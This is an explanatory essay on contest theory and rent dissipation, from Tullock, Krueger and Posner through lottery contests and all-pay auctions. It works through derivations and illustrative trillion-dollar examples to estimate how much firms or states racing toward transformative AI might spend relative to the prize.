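# Contest theory and the cost of racing to transformative AI

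## What is a contest, and what does it mean to dissipate a prize?

Contest theory is the economic study of competitions in which no participant recovers what it spends, whether it wins or loses. In lobbying, the usual example, several companies hire lobbyists to win one government contract. Only one company gets it, and none gets the lobbyists' fees back. Lawsuits, election campaigns, wars and patent races work in much the same way. Economists have recently applied the theory to companies and states competing to build transformative AI, which means AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The theory is of interest there because rivals for the same prize may together spend as much as it is worth, which leaves them as a group no richer than if nobody had tried to win it.

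### Two firms and a prize of 100

Suppose two firms compete for a licence worth 100 to either of them. Firm A spends 30 trying to win it and firm B spends 20. Both firms lose what they spent, whoever wins, whereas the loser of an ordinary auction pays nothing.

The 100 is the *prize*, which is what winning is worth to a contestant, in present value, before subtracting what it spent to win. The 30 and the 20 are *outlays*, which are what each contestant spends trying to win and cannot recover. If A wins, A gains 70 and B loses 20. If B wins, B gains 80 and A loses 30. Either way, their combined gain is 50, because they spent 50 competing for the 100. The *dissipation ratio* is total outlays divided by the prize, here 0.5. At a ratio of one, called *full dissipation*, contestants as a group expect no profit.

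The *contest success function* is the rule that turns everyone's spending into each contestant's chance of winning. Suppose it works like a raffle, so that a firm's chance equals its share of total spending. Then A wins with probability 60% and expects a profit of 60 − 30 = 30, while B expects 40 − 20 = 20. But A would do slightly better by cutting back to 25 (expected profit 30.6), and B would do better by spending a little more. They stop adjusting when each spends 25. If one firm then raised its spending to 35, its expected profit would fall from 25 to 23.3, and if it cut to 15, its expected profit would fall to 22.5. Spending 25 each is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no contestant can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

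If only the rule changes, so that the higher spender wins for certain, outlays of 25 each can't last, since either firm could spend 26 and take the whole prize. The firms keep outbidding each other until their outlays approach 100, when one does better to spend nothing. The other then has no reason to spend more than a token amount, and the outbidding starts again. Since no pair of fixed outlays is stable, the equilibrium is in *mixed strategies*, where each firm picks its outlay at random from a chosen distribution so that its rival can't predict it and spend slightly more.

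### Tullock, Krueger and Posner

The worry about dissipation began with a puzzle about monopoly. Economists use the word *rent* for what a producer receives above the minimum it would have accepted, and a monopolist's extra profit is a rent. When a monopolist raises its price, some customers pay more and others stop buying. Mid-century textbooks treated the higher payments as a transfer from customers to the firm, not a loss to society. They counted only the deadweight loss as a social cost, meaning what the customers who stop buying lose and nobody gains. On the standard diagram, the deadweight loss is a small triangle next to the large rectangle of the transfer.

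Economists who measured the triangles found very small losses. Arnold Harberger put the loss for the United States at around 0.1% of gross national product (GNP), according to *Gordon Tullock*, a short biography from Econlib. This was awkward for economists, who had denounced monopoly for decades. Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) opens with Robert Mundell's warning that, unless economists re-examined their tools, someone would conclude "that economics has ceased to be important."

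Tullock looked at the rectangle, which is a pure transfer, as theft is. Theft still wastes resources, because thieves put time and tools into stealing, householders put money into locks, and none of that effort produces anything. A firm that spends money to get a tariff or keep rivals out of its market wastes resources in the same way. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) later gave the example of a firm that spends $99 to secure a monopoly profit of $100. Proper accounts will then show a profit of $1, so an economist who looked only at the accounts would think the monopoly hardly mattered. The *American Economic Review* rejected Tullock's original paper as wrong, the *Journal of Political Economy* rejected it as already well known, and the *Southern Economic Journal* rejected it as wrong, before a new and obscure journal accepted it.

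Anne Krueger reached the same idea independently in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), which gave it the name that stuck, *rent-seeking*. The paper is about import licences in developing countries. Where a government handed out licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms built capacity they didn't need in order to claim a bigger share. Where it divided them among all applicants, too many undersized wholesalers went into business. Where officials decided case by case, people travelled to the capital, hired the officials' relatives or paid bribes. In Krueger's model, workers keep leaving farming to compete for licences until the average return from competing falls to the farm wage, at which point the wasted labour is worth exactly as much as the rents. Rents came to 7.3% of national income in India in 1964, and those from import licences alone came to about 15%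 of GNP in Turkey in 1968.

Those two percentages are estimates of the prizes, and nobody had measured the outlays. Tollison's survey of the field, *The economic theory of rent seeking* (2012), reports Krueger as suggesting that 7% of Indian GNP "was wasted", but Krueger allowed that reading only "if one believes that there is competition for the rents". Henderson, the editor of Econlib's encyclopedia, points out that Krueger never estimated what share of the rents people used up in trying to get them. Henderson adds that Tullock himself later thought, tentatively, that rent-seeking outlays in democracies were not very large.

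The legal scholar Richard Posner filled the gap by assuming that becoming a monopolist is itself a competitive business, so that the expected profit from trying is zero. He made this assumption in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner 1974), a working paper that became a much-cited article in 1975. He also assumed that inputs such as lobbyists and lawyers are available at constant cost, so that a dollar spent is a dollar of resources used. In his example, ten firms with equal chances compete for a monopoly worth $1 million, and each spends $100,000. The winner gains $900,000 after expenses and the nine losers lose $900,000 between them, so the firms' total spending equals the value of the monopoly. Posner thought the cost of getting monopolies had escaped notice because most of it lies in failed attempts, which leave no monopoly to study.

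Posner defended this assumption as standard in economics and reasonable "pending better evidence than we have", but his wording treated two different conditions as one. The first is that firms spend until the last dollar raises their expected winnings by exactly a dollar, as any profit-seeking firm would. The second is that expected profit is zero. The raffle above meets the first condition when each firm spends 25, yet half the prize remains as profit. If each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, which is how Tollison describes Posner's contest, then one of the ten firms could halve its spending to $50,000 while the others spent the same as before. It would still have a 5.3% chance of winning the million dollars, and its expected profit would rise from zero to about $2,600. So ten firms spending $100,000 each are not in a Nash equilibrium and would spend less.

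Later theorists showed that full dissipation, which Posner had assumed, holds only under certain conditions. It can result from free entry, because new firms keep arriving as long as any profit is left. It can also result when spending affects the outcome strongly enough, and *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows exactly how strongly for one class of contests. Full dissipation is hard to get without such conditions. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) describes it as a paradox of the older literature that explaining full dissipation with strategic contestants required an unrealistically large number of them. Tollison regards exact dissipation as a useful starting point but thinks real contestants more plausibly spend less than the prize.

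### Spending, profit and social loss

In Posner's model, the contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth, they make no profit, and society loses everything they spent. Outside the model, these three outcomes do not always occur together, so showing one is not enough to establish the others.

We can't tell from contestants' spending whether they profited unless we also know the prize. An industry that spends $500 billion gains $1.5 trillion if the prize is $2 trillion, but loses $100 billion if the prize is $400 billion. The winner's profit is also a poor guide to how entrants did overall. In Posner's example, the winner turned $100,000 into $1 million, but the average entrant made no profit.

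Social loss is even harder to infer from what contestants spend. Three contests could have identical accounts, each with a prize of 100, two firms that spend 50 each, and an expected profit of zero.

- The firms hire lobbyists to win a monopoly over a product that already exists. Customers lose 100 in higher prices, the firms keep none of it, and 100 worth of lobbyists' time has produced nothing. Society is 100 poorer, before adding the triangle.
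- The firms give the money to an official in bribes. Customers lose 100 and the official gains 100, so on paper society is no poorer.
- The firms pay for research on a medicine that is worth 250 to patients, after the cost of making it, and for which the winner can charge 100 above that cost. Society is 150 better off.

Scholars disagree about whether bribes count as a cost of rent-seeking. Tollison treats a bribe as a transfer and excludes it. Posner and Krueger had both argued earlier that bribes make official posts lucrative, so the posts themselves become prizes. In Krueger's account, people study for years to qualify for them and stay unemployed while they wait for an appointment. That seems right as far as it goes, but here too nobody has measured the dissipation ratio, which is the share of the bribe money that competition for the posts wastes.

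Much real spending is partly wasted, like the lobbyist's, and partly useful, like spending on the medicine. Posner observed that when American regulators held air fares above cost, airlines competed by offering better service until they earned only an ordinary return. Passengers benefited from the better service, but by less than it cost to provide. Posner also made an exception for patents, because if the market alone would produce too little invention, the prospect of a monopoly may raise it to about the right amount. Spending on AI is at least partly useful, since the chips and researchers it pays for produce models that people use.

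The opposite mismatch can also occur, where contestants keep most of the prize while outsiders suffer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share a risk of catastrophe. Their payoffs exclude benefits to consumers and any losses that fall outside the labs' own stakes. A dissipation ratio also excludes these effects, so judging whether the race is good for everyone else requires other information.

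### What the winner of an AI race would get

For a company, the obvious prize is profit, especially the lasting market position that produces it. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, treats the AI boom as a contest among firms for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use as their leading example a contest in which each firm continuously earns a share of a prize, and the share depends on how its technology compares with its rival's. They note that the players could also be states, such as the United States and China. A state might want military superiority or political leverage, which have no market price, or might mainly want to keep a rival from having them. If losing means living under the rival's terms, the gap between winning and losing, which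 drives spending, may be much bigger than anything the winner gains beyond avoiding that outcome.

Even the commercial prize is very hard to estimate. Wachter and Wachter (2026) begin *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* with the wide gap between existing estimates. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects the industry to spend trillions of dollars a year on infrastructure before 2030, which would make sense only if the return were enormously larger. Wachter and Wachter try to settle the question by working backwards from big technology firms' investments. They assume that the marginal investment just breaks even and calculate how productive AI must become for that to happen. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage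 points to cumulative economic growth by 2030.

This is a sensible way to find out what investors expect, but we can't use it to calculate the dissipation ratio, because it estimates the value of the investment from the amount invested, and the ratio needs separate measures of the two. In a contest, part of what the last dollar buys may also be a rival's customers. If so, the same investment is consistent with a smaller boom than Wachter and Wachter infer.

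The prize is only the part of the economy-wide gain that the winner can keep while its lead lasts. Its size depends on how closely rivals follow and how cheaply they sell, and it may not be a fixed sum. *Search Contests* (2026) makes this point about AI laboratories tuning their model designs, where a firm's earnings depend on how good its own result is and more than one firm can profit. In Gan's model, a catastrophe wipes out every lab's stake, so the expected value of the prize depends partly on how recklessly the labs pursue it.

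### The three families of model

Theorists have mostly studied three kinds of contest, which differ in how spending determines the winner. In a *Tullock contest*, spending more improves a contestant's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. A raffle is the simplest example. In an *all-pay auction*, the contestant who spends the most is certain to win, and the losers pay too. In a *patent race*, spending more raises a contestant's chance of making a discovery per unit of time (the *hazard rate*), so the discovery tends to come sooner, and the first to make it wins the prize.

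Contest models can overlap. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, identified conditions under which a patent race and a Tullock contest are the same game, so some results about lobbyists also apply to laboratories without a new derivation.

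## How much do rivals spend when money only buys better odds?

Tullock returned to the subject in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), which gave contest theory its most widely used model. In it, a contestant's chance of winning is its outlay raised to a power r, divided by the sum of everyone's outlays raised to the same power. If contestant i spends xᵢ and there are n contestants, then

chance that i wins = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

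The power r is the contest's *decisiveness*, or how strongly outspending a rival raises the chance of winning. Suppose one of two firms spends twice as much as the other. If r is 0, money makes no difference and each firm wins half the time. The bigger spender wins 59% of the time if r is 0.5, 67% if r is 1, 80% if r is 2 and 97% if r is 5. When r is 1, the model is the raffle from the previous section, which economists call a *lottery contest*. As r grows without limit, the model approaches an all-pay auction.

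### Deriving what each rival spends

Suppose n rivals all value the prize at V, care only about expected profit, and decide how much to spend at the same time. One rival spends x, has a chance p of winning, and is thinking of spending 1% more.

1. The extra 1% raises xʳ by about r%. The rival's odds, meaning its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, therefore also rise by r%.
2. When the odds rise by 1%, the chance of winning rises by p(1 − p) percentage points. From an even chance, that is a quarter of a point. So the extra spending adds r·p(1 − p) points, which are worth r·p(1 − p)·V/100.
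3. The extra spending costs x/100. The rival stops where the gain equals the cost, which gives x = r·p(1 − p)·V.
4. Identical rivals spend the same amount in equilibrium, so each has a chance of 1/n, and p(1 − p) becomes (n − 1)/n².

Each rival therefore spends r(n − 1)V/n², and together they spend r(n − 1)V/n. Each rival's expected winnings are V/n, so its expected profit after spending is V(n − r(n − 1))/n². *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, derives the same formulas and proves that no other equilibrium exists when r is at most one.

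Take an invented prize of $10 trillion and a lottery contest, so that r is one.

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5 trillion | $5 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 3 | $2.2 trillion | $6.7 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 5 | $1.6 trillion | $8 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| 10 | $0.9 trillion | $9 trillion | $0.1 trillion |

More rivals raise total spending but lower what each one spends. As the field grows from two firms to ten, each firm's budget falls from $2.5 trillion to $0.9 trillion, while total spending nearly doubles. Someone who saw only one firm's budget might therefore wrongly conclude that the race was cooling.

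Total spending rises with the number of rivals because each buyer bears less of the loss that an extra raffle ticket causes. Every new ticket makes all the existing tickets worth a little less, including those its buyer already holds. With two equal rivals, half of that loss falls on the buyer, which is a good reason to stop early. With ten, only a tenth does. As the field grows, the buyer's share shrinks towards zero and total spending approaches the full value of the prize.

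The dissipation ratio here is r(n − 1)/n, which does not depend on the prize's value V, so doubling the prize doubles every rival's spending. This is useful for studying AI, where the value of the prize is so hard to estimate, but it depends on the form of the model. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) contrasts Tullock's contest with one in which chance enters differently and the cost of effort rises with its square. In the second contest, the ratio grows in proportion to the prize.

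### When spending counts for more

The formulas stop describing an equilibrium once r is too high. Suppose two rivals compete for the $10 trillion and r is 3. Under the formula, each would spend $7.5 trillion for an even chance at the prize. That is an expected loss of $2.5 trillion, so either would do better to spend nothing. Expected profit is zero or more only if r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals, 1.5 for three and about 1.1 for ten. At that limit, total spending equals V.

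Above that limit, some rivals may stay out. Perez-Castrillo and Verdier (1992), in *A General Analysis of Rent-Seeking Games*, worked out all the equilibria in which no rival randomizes its spending, and stressed that they depend on how a rival's best level of spending changes with what the others spend. Suppose ten firms could compete for the $10 trillion and r is 1.5. In one equilibrium, three firms spend about $3.3 trillion each, so their total spending equals the prize, and the other seven spend nothing. In another, two firms spend $3.75 trillion each and expect a profit of $1.25 trillion each, while the other eight spend nothing.

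The other eight firms don't join the two making that profit because small outlays buy very little chance of winning when r is above one. A firm that spends a tenth as much as a single rival has about a 3% chance of winning, compared with 9% in a raffle. A newcomer would have to spend heavily to have a real chance, and against two firms already spending $3.75 trillion each, it would lose money whatever it spent. So a contest that strongly rewards spending can end up with fewer contestants and some profit left over.

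When r is above 2, even two rivals have no stable pair of fixed outlays, so they must use mixed strategies, randomizing how much they spend. Much of Tullock's 1980 paper covers such cases, in which the formula gives a total larger than the prize. Economists later proved that rational rivals never spend more than the prize in total on average, because each can always spend nothing. With two equal rivals and r above 2, there is an equilibrium in which their total spending equals the prize on average, though it may be higher or lower in any one contest.

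### Unequal rivals

The analysis so far assumes that every rival values the prize equally. In practice, a company with a large business to protect might value leadership in AI more than a start-up does, and one government might fear losing the race more than another does.

The rule from step 3 still works if each rival uses its own valuation. Let two rivals in a lottery contest value the prize at v₁ and v₂. One rival's chance of losing is the other's chance of winning, so p(1 − p) is the same number for both, and their outlays are in the same proportion as their valuations. In a raffle, their chances are in that proportion too, so the first rival wins with probability v₁/(v₁ + v₂). Multiplying p(1 − p) by v₁ + v₂ gives the total:

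total outlay = v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂)

If both rivals value the prize at $10 trillion, they spend $5 trillion in total, as in the table. If one values it at $15 trillion and the other at $5 trillion, the average is the same but total spending falls to $3.75 trillion. The weaker rival spends less because it has less to gain. The stronger one can then spend less than it would against a rival that also valued the prize at $15 trillion, and still have a three in four chance of winning.

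A wider gap between the rivals' valuations can also raise total spending. If one rival's valuation rises from $10 trillion to $20 trillion while the other's stays at $10 trillion, the total rises from $5 trillion to $6.7 trillion. But the total can never exceed the smaller valuation, however much the keener rival wants to win. If a state would pay almost anything to lead in AI but its only rival has little interest, the two of them won't spend very much.

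The stronger rival may prefer the contest to a free coin toss for the prize. If the rivals value the prize at $15 trillion and $5 trillion, the stronger one expects a profit of $8.4 trillion from the contest but only $7.5 trillion from the coin toss. Corchón shows that the stronger rival prefers the contest whenever its valuation is more than about 2.4 times the other's. It would then be hard to persuade it to accept a truce that gave both sides equal chances, even though the truce would save everything the two of them spend.

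Rivals can also differ in how effective their spending is. If both value the prize at $10 trillion, but each dollar the first spends counts for four times as much as a dollar from the second, the first wins 80% of the time and each spends $1.6 trillion, for a total of $3.2 trillion. Equal budgets are therefore weak evidence that two laboratories are evenly matched.

With three or more unequal rivals, some may not compete at all. If the others already spend a total of X in a raffle, a newcomer's first dollar buys a chance of 1/X, so it is worth spending only if the newcomer values the prize at more than X. If two rivals each value the prize at $10 trillion and together spend $5 trillion, a third that values it at $4 trillion stays out.

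### What sets the number of rivals

If all firms value the prize equally and the contest is a raffle, the same reasoning implies that every firm should enter, because total spending is always below V and a new entrant's first dollar therefore adds more than a dollar to its expected winnings. Real contests have few contestants partly because firms must spend money before they have any chance of winning. An AI laboratory needs a research team and a large cluster of chips before it can compete to build the leading model.

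If this fixed cost, F, doesn't improve the chance of winning, each of n rivals in a lottery contest expects a profit of V/n² before paying it. Firms enter as long as V/n² is at least F, so the number of rivals is the square root of V/F, rounded down. With a prize of $10 trillion and a fixed cost of $500 billion, four firms enter, and each expects $625 billion before the fixed cost and $125 billion after it. If a fifth firm entered, each would expect only $400 billion before the fixed cost, which wouldn't cover it.

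Because the number of firms varies inversely with the square root of the fixed cost, that cost must fall a long way before many more firms can enter. Cutting it from $500 billion to $100 billion raises the number from four to ten.

The four firms spend $7.5 trillion trying to win and $2 trillion on entry, for a total of $9.5 trillion of the $10 trillion. Lowering decisiveness, r, to 0.5 with the same fixed cost leaves more profit to share at any given number of rivals, so ten firms enter instead of four. They spend $4.5 trillion trying to win and $5 trillion on entry, which is again $9.5 trillion. The money they save on outdoing each other goes into duplicate laboratories. A rule that made spending less effective, such as one forcing the leader to share its results, might therefore save much less than the formula for a fixed number of rivals implies.

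Corchón derives the same square root from a model in which, as in Krueger's, people can choose productive work instead of the contest. What they could earn from that work replaces the fixed cost, so a fall in ordinary earnings draws more people into the contest. Applied to AI, this would mean that the number of laboratories depends on the prize and on what else investors and researchers could do with their money and time.

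This account assumes that firms can see how many others have entered. If they must decide at the same time, they may get the number wrong. *Search Contests* includes a case in which the prize is worth less than the total cost of one attempt by every player. Each player then enters with some probability, chosen so that the gain from entering alone balances the loss from entering alongside many others. Sometimes too many enter and they lose money as a group, even though each made a reasonable decision.

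### Where the formula comes from

Tullock proposed his formula without deriving it from more basic assumptions. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, showed which assumptions it is equivalent to. Corchón's summary of the proof lists five general ones: anyone who spends something has some chance; spending more raises one's own chance and lowers everyone else's; chances depend on the outlays, not on who makes them; firms outside the contest don't affect it; and if one contestant is removed, the others' chances keep the same proportions to each other. A sixth assumption is that only relative spending counts, so doubling every outlay, or measuring in euros instead of dollars, changes nobody's chance. Tullock's formula is the only one that satisfies all six, and r can take any value for which spending more raises one's chance.

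The assumption about removing a contestant is the most doubtful, and Corchón gives a counterexample from sport. Three teams play a league, meeting each other twice, with three points for a win and one for a draw. Team 1 beats team 2 once and draws with it once. Team 2 beats team 3 twice. Either team 1 or team 3 wins both of their matches, with equal probability. If team 1 wins them, it wins the league with ten points. If team 3 wins them, team 2 wins the league with seven. So teams 1 and 2 each have an even chance of winning the league, and team 3 has none. Yet without team 3, team 1 would be certain to win. Similarly, a laboratory that gives away a good model may have no hope of leading the AI market, but it could take customers mainly from one of the leaders and so help the other.

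A Tullock contest assumes that only relative spending counts, so if all the others spend zero, a single dollar wins the entire prize. Zero spending by everyone is therefore never an equilibrium, but this result comes from the formula rather than from evidence about rivalry.

Skaperdas also derived a different formula for contests in which only the absolute gap between contestants matters. In a raffle, a firm that spends $20 billion against a rival's $10 billion wins 67% of the time, while one that spends $210 billion against $200 billion wins 51% of the time. Under the difference formula, both firms have the same chance of winning. Gan applies this formula to AI laboratories but uses arrival dates instead of spending, so the odds would not change if every lab arrived a month earlier. The difference formula seems better for time, because a six-month lead is probably worth about as much in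 a three-year race as in a four-year one. Relative spending is more natural for money, because an extra $10 billion matters much less to a laboratory that already spends $200 billion than to one that spends $10 billion.

### How decisive is spending on AI?

In these models, r measures how reliably the rival with more compute and staff wins. It matters as much as the number of rivals, because total spending is proportional to r as long as the formula holds. Three rivals competing for a $10 trillion prize together spend $3.3 trillion if r is 0.5, $6.7 trillion if r is 1, and the full $10 trillion if r is 1.5.

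Gan's results are also very sensitive to decisiveness. In the main version of the model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, and labs put half of their compute into research on more capable models. Halving the decisiveness lowers that share to 8%, and doubling it raises the share to 95%, the most the model allows. Gan assumed that racing labs would use half their compute this way and chose the decisiveness that produced that result, so the figure of 2.5 isn't evidence about real labs.

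*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined how well compute predicts performance across 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compared each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning with its training compute, release date and developer. For the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Anthropic likewise calls compute "the most important ingredient" for developing frontier models, in an essay that also praises American controls on chip exports.

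That finding does not establish that r is high, because it is mostly about improvement over time. Between the first and last periods in the data, the compute behind the top model grew almost 5,000-fold, so compute was bound to explain most of the improvement. In a contest, rivals train models at about the same time, with budgets that may differ by a factor of two or three, and what matters is which one comes out ahead. Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the differences in performance.

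Mertens and colleagues' other main finding bears more directly on r. After they allowed for compute, release date and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would still have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. If luck varies by that much, a laboratory that spends twice as much as its rival could easily lose.

A rough calculation turns this spread into a value of r. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) explains that Tullock's contest results when performance depends on effort plus luck and the luck follows a particular distribution. Suppose the lab with the most effective compute wins, where effective compute means actual compute multiplied by luck of this kind. A 41-fold spread then implies an r of about 0.8. A lab with twice its only rival's compute would have a 64% chance of winning, and three equal rivals would together spend about $5.5 trillion of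 a $10 trillion prize.

That estimate is probably too low for the leading laboratories. The 41-fold spread includes deliberate choices, such as specialising a model for one kind of task, and many of the models are small ones not built to lead the field. Laboratories can also test ideas on a small scale before committing to an expensive training run, which reduces the role of luck. If the spread at the frontier were fivefold, r would be about 1.9, and there would be room for only two rivals, who would spend about $9.6 trillion. Plausible values of r therefore range from one that leaves almost half the prize as profit to one that leaves almost none, and the data can't yet narrow that range much.

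There are also reasons to expect a lower r. It measures the effect of money rather than compute, and if the price of chips and power rises as laboratories buy more of them, each extra dollar buys less. The model with the best test score may also not win the most customers, since they may stay with a model they already use or choose a cheaper one that is nearly as good. Either would weaken the link between what a laboratory spends and what it wins.

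Staff are harder to place in the model. Mertens and colleagues found that lasting differences between developers explained 14–18% of the variation in performance, and better engineers may be one cause. If a rival can hire those engineers away, their pay counts as contest spending and their skill raises r. If it can't, the developer's dollars count for more than the rival's, as in the case described above, and both sides spend less.

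## When do rivals together spend the whole prize?

In a raffle, two equal rivals together spend half of the prize's value, and ten spend 90%. In an all-pay auction, where the highest spender is certain to win, two equal rivals together spend the full value on average, and adding more rivals doesn't change the total. People often have this result in mind when they predict that AI companies will spend everything they hope to win. The result depends on several conditions, some of which fail easily.

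### Deriving the equilibrium

Suppose n rivals all value the prize at V, know this about each other, and choose at the same time how much to spend. As with the two firms competing for a licence worth 100, no fixed spending levels are stable, because the rivals would keep outbidding each other until one of them would do better by spending nothing.

Rivals therefore randomize. When they all do so in the same way, four steps give the probabilities.

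1. No rival spends any one positive amount, such as exactly 40, with a probability above zero. If it did, the others would never spend just under 40, because spending just over 40 would win noticeably more often. The first rival could then spend a little less than 40 without reducing its chance of winning.
2. The range of outlays starts at zero. A rival that spent the lowest amount in the range would be certain to lose, so it would rather spend nothing.
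3. A rival randomizes only among outlays that offer the same expected profit, since otherwise it would always choose the best one. Spending nothing earns nothing, so every outlay in the range has an expected profit of zero.
4. Let F(x) be the probability that a given rival spends x or less. An outlay of x wins if all n − 1 others spend less, which happens with probability F(x) raised to the power n − 1. For expected profit to be zero, V times that probability must equal x.

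Solving for F gives

F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n − 1))

Under this formula, each rival spends V/n on average, so the n rivals together spend V on average. The same total follows from simple accounting, because one rival always wins the prize and combined winnings are therefore always V. If combined expected profit is zero, combined spending must also average V.

With two rivals and a prize of $10 trillion, each firm is equally likely to spend any amount between zero and $10 trillion. A firm that spends $3 trillion wins 30% of the time, so its expected winnings are also $3 trillion. With ten rivals, each spends $1 trillion on average, but a given firm spends less than $20 billion half the time and more than $5 trillion about 7% of the time. A race among ten equal firms would therefore tend to produce several token efforts and a few enormous ones.

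In *The all-pay auction with complete information*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) worked out all the equilibria and found infinitely many when three or more rivals are equal. At least two rivals always randomize over the whole range from zero to V, but the others may spend nothing some or all of the time. For example, one of three firms might spend nothing half the time and at least $2.5 trillion otherwise. That firm would spend $2.9 trillion on average, and the other two would average $3.5 trillion each. In every equilibrium, expected total spending is V and no rival expects a profit.

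### Spending more than the prize is worth

Total spending in any one contest may be far from V. Two rivals competing for $10 trillion could spend almost nothing or almost $20 trillion between them. They spend more than the prize half the time, and more than $15 trillion one time in eight. The chance of spending more than the prize falls to about 44% as the number of rivals grows without limit (Baye, de Vries and Kovenock, 1997, *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests*).

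The winner never loses money, because no rival spends more than V. The higher of the two outlays averages $6.7 trillion and the lower $3.3 trillion, so on average the winner gains $3.3 trillion and the loser loses the same amount. A race to transformative AI might happen only once. If the companies together spent more than the prize turned out to be worth, that alone wouldn't show that any of them had been foolish to enter.

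### When one rival wants the prize more

*Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) studies rivals who value the prize differently. Suppose one firm values it at 100 and the other at 50, and both know this. The weaker firm will never spend more than 50, so the stronger firm can secure a profit of almost 50 by spending slightly more than 50. In equilibrium, the stronger firm's expected profit is exactly 50.

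For the stronger firm to expect 50 whatever it spends, even a tiny outlay must win half the time. The weaker firm must therefore spend nothing half the time, and otherwise it picks any amount up to 50 with equal probability. The stronger firm always picks an amount up to 50 in that way. Their average outlays are 12.5 and 25, for a total of 37.5. With valuations of v₁ and v₂, where v₁ is the larger,

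expected total = (v₂/2)(1 + v₂/v₁)

The table compares this total with the total in a raffle when the stronger rival values the prize at 100.

| Weaker rival's valuation | Total in an all-pay auction | Total in a raffle | Stronger rival's expected profit in the auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 90 | 85.5 | 47.4 | 10 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 25 | 15.6 | 20 | 75 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 90 |

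Rivals who differ no longer spend the whole prize between them. When the weaker rival's valuation is below about 41% of the stronger one's, total spending is even lower in the all-pay auction than in the raffle. A weak rival can always buy a small chance of winning in a raffle, but a small outlay in an all-pay auction usually buys nothing.

The effect of one rival valuing the prize more also differs between the two models. If two firms each value the prize at $10 trillion, doubling one firm's valuation raises total spending in the raffle. In an all-pay auction, it lowers the total from $10 trillion to $7.5 trillion, because the other firm gives up more often.

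Differences in ability have a similar effect. As Baye and colleagues note, a contestant with lower costs behaves like one with a higher valuation. If both firms value the prize at V but one gets m times as much from each dollar, the formula implies that they spend V/m in total. For a $10 trillion prize and m = 1.5, total spending would fall to $6.7 trillion, and the more able firm would keep the other $3.3 trillion as expected profit.

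In an all-pay auction, a third firm that values the prize less than the other two do spends nothing. If the other two value it at 100 and 50, a third firm that values it at 40 would stay out of the auction but would join a raffle, where the other two spend only 33.3 in total. Even if the third firm also valued the prize at 50, its entry into the auction wouldn't raise the expected total above 37.5 and could lower it to about 36.2. Hillman and Riley used unequal valuations to explain why few groups compete for most political favours and why they spend little compared with what the favours are worth.

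### When rivals don't know each other's valuations

Companies rarely know exactly what a prize is worth to a competitor. Suppose each of two firms knows its own valuation, but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. They no longer need to randomize their spending, because neither can already predict what the other will spend. In equilibrium, a firm with valuation v spends v²/200. If its valuation is 80, it spends 32 and wins 80% of the time, so its expected profit is 0.8 × 80 − 32 = 32.

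The two firms together spend 33.3 on average, the same as the average lower valuation. The higher valuation averages 66.7, so half of the prize's value to the firm that values it more remains as profit. Kirkegaard (2010) shows in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* that expected total spending equals the expected lower valuation whenever two firms' valuations come from the same distribution. Economists call the remaining profit *information rent*, because a firm earns it by knowing something that its rival doesn't. If the possible valuations are all close together, the profit is small and dissipation is almost complete.

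Private valuations also change the effect of inequality. Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions*, analysed two bidders whose valuations come from different distributions, and Kirkegaard used their method to study what happens when one of two equal firms becomes slightly stronger. Total spending falls if valuations are known, but if they are private, both firms spend more on average. The stronger firm spends more when its valuation is at the top of its new range, so a rival that also values the prize highly has to spend more to keep up. If all valuations in each firm's range are equally likely, total spending keeps rising until one firm's range is about twelve times as wide as the other's.

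Part of that rise occurs because the prize is now worth more to one firm. When Kirkegaard made one firm slightly stronger and the other weaker by the same amount, total spending hardly changed. So the steep fall near the top of the table, from 100 to 85.5, depends on firms knowing each other's valuations exactly. A large gap can still reduce spending a lot if the firms have a good idea of each other's valuations.

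### Removing the strongest rival

When contestants know how much each of them values the prize, total spending can rise if the strongest contestant leaves. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) found this in *Rigging the lobbying process*, which models a politician who wants as much money as possible from lobbyists. The politician may do best to exclude the lobbyists who value the favour most.

*Exclusion in the all-pay auction* (Fehr and Schmid, 2017) uses three bidders who value the prize at 51, 16 and 15. If all three take part, the third spends nothing and the second spends nothing 69% of the time, so the expected total is 10.5. Without the first bidder, the other two value the prize almost equally, and the expected total rises to 14.5. The first bidder would have spent 8 on average, but the other two increase their spending by more than that.

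Suppose one AI laboratory is far ahead of two closely matched followers. If a government barred the leader to calm the race, the two followers might spend more than all three had before. By the same reasoning, a lead so large that the others give up reduces total spending, though it may bring other dangers.

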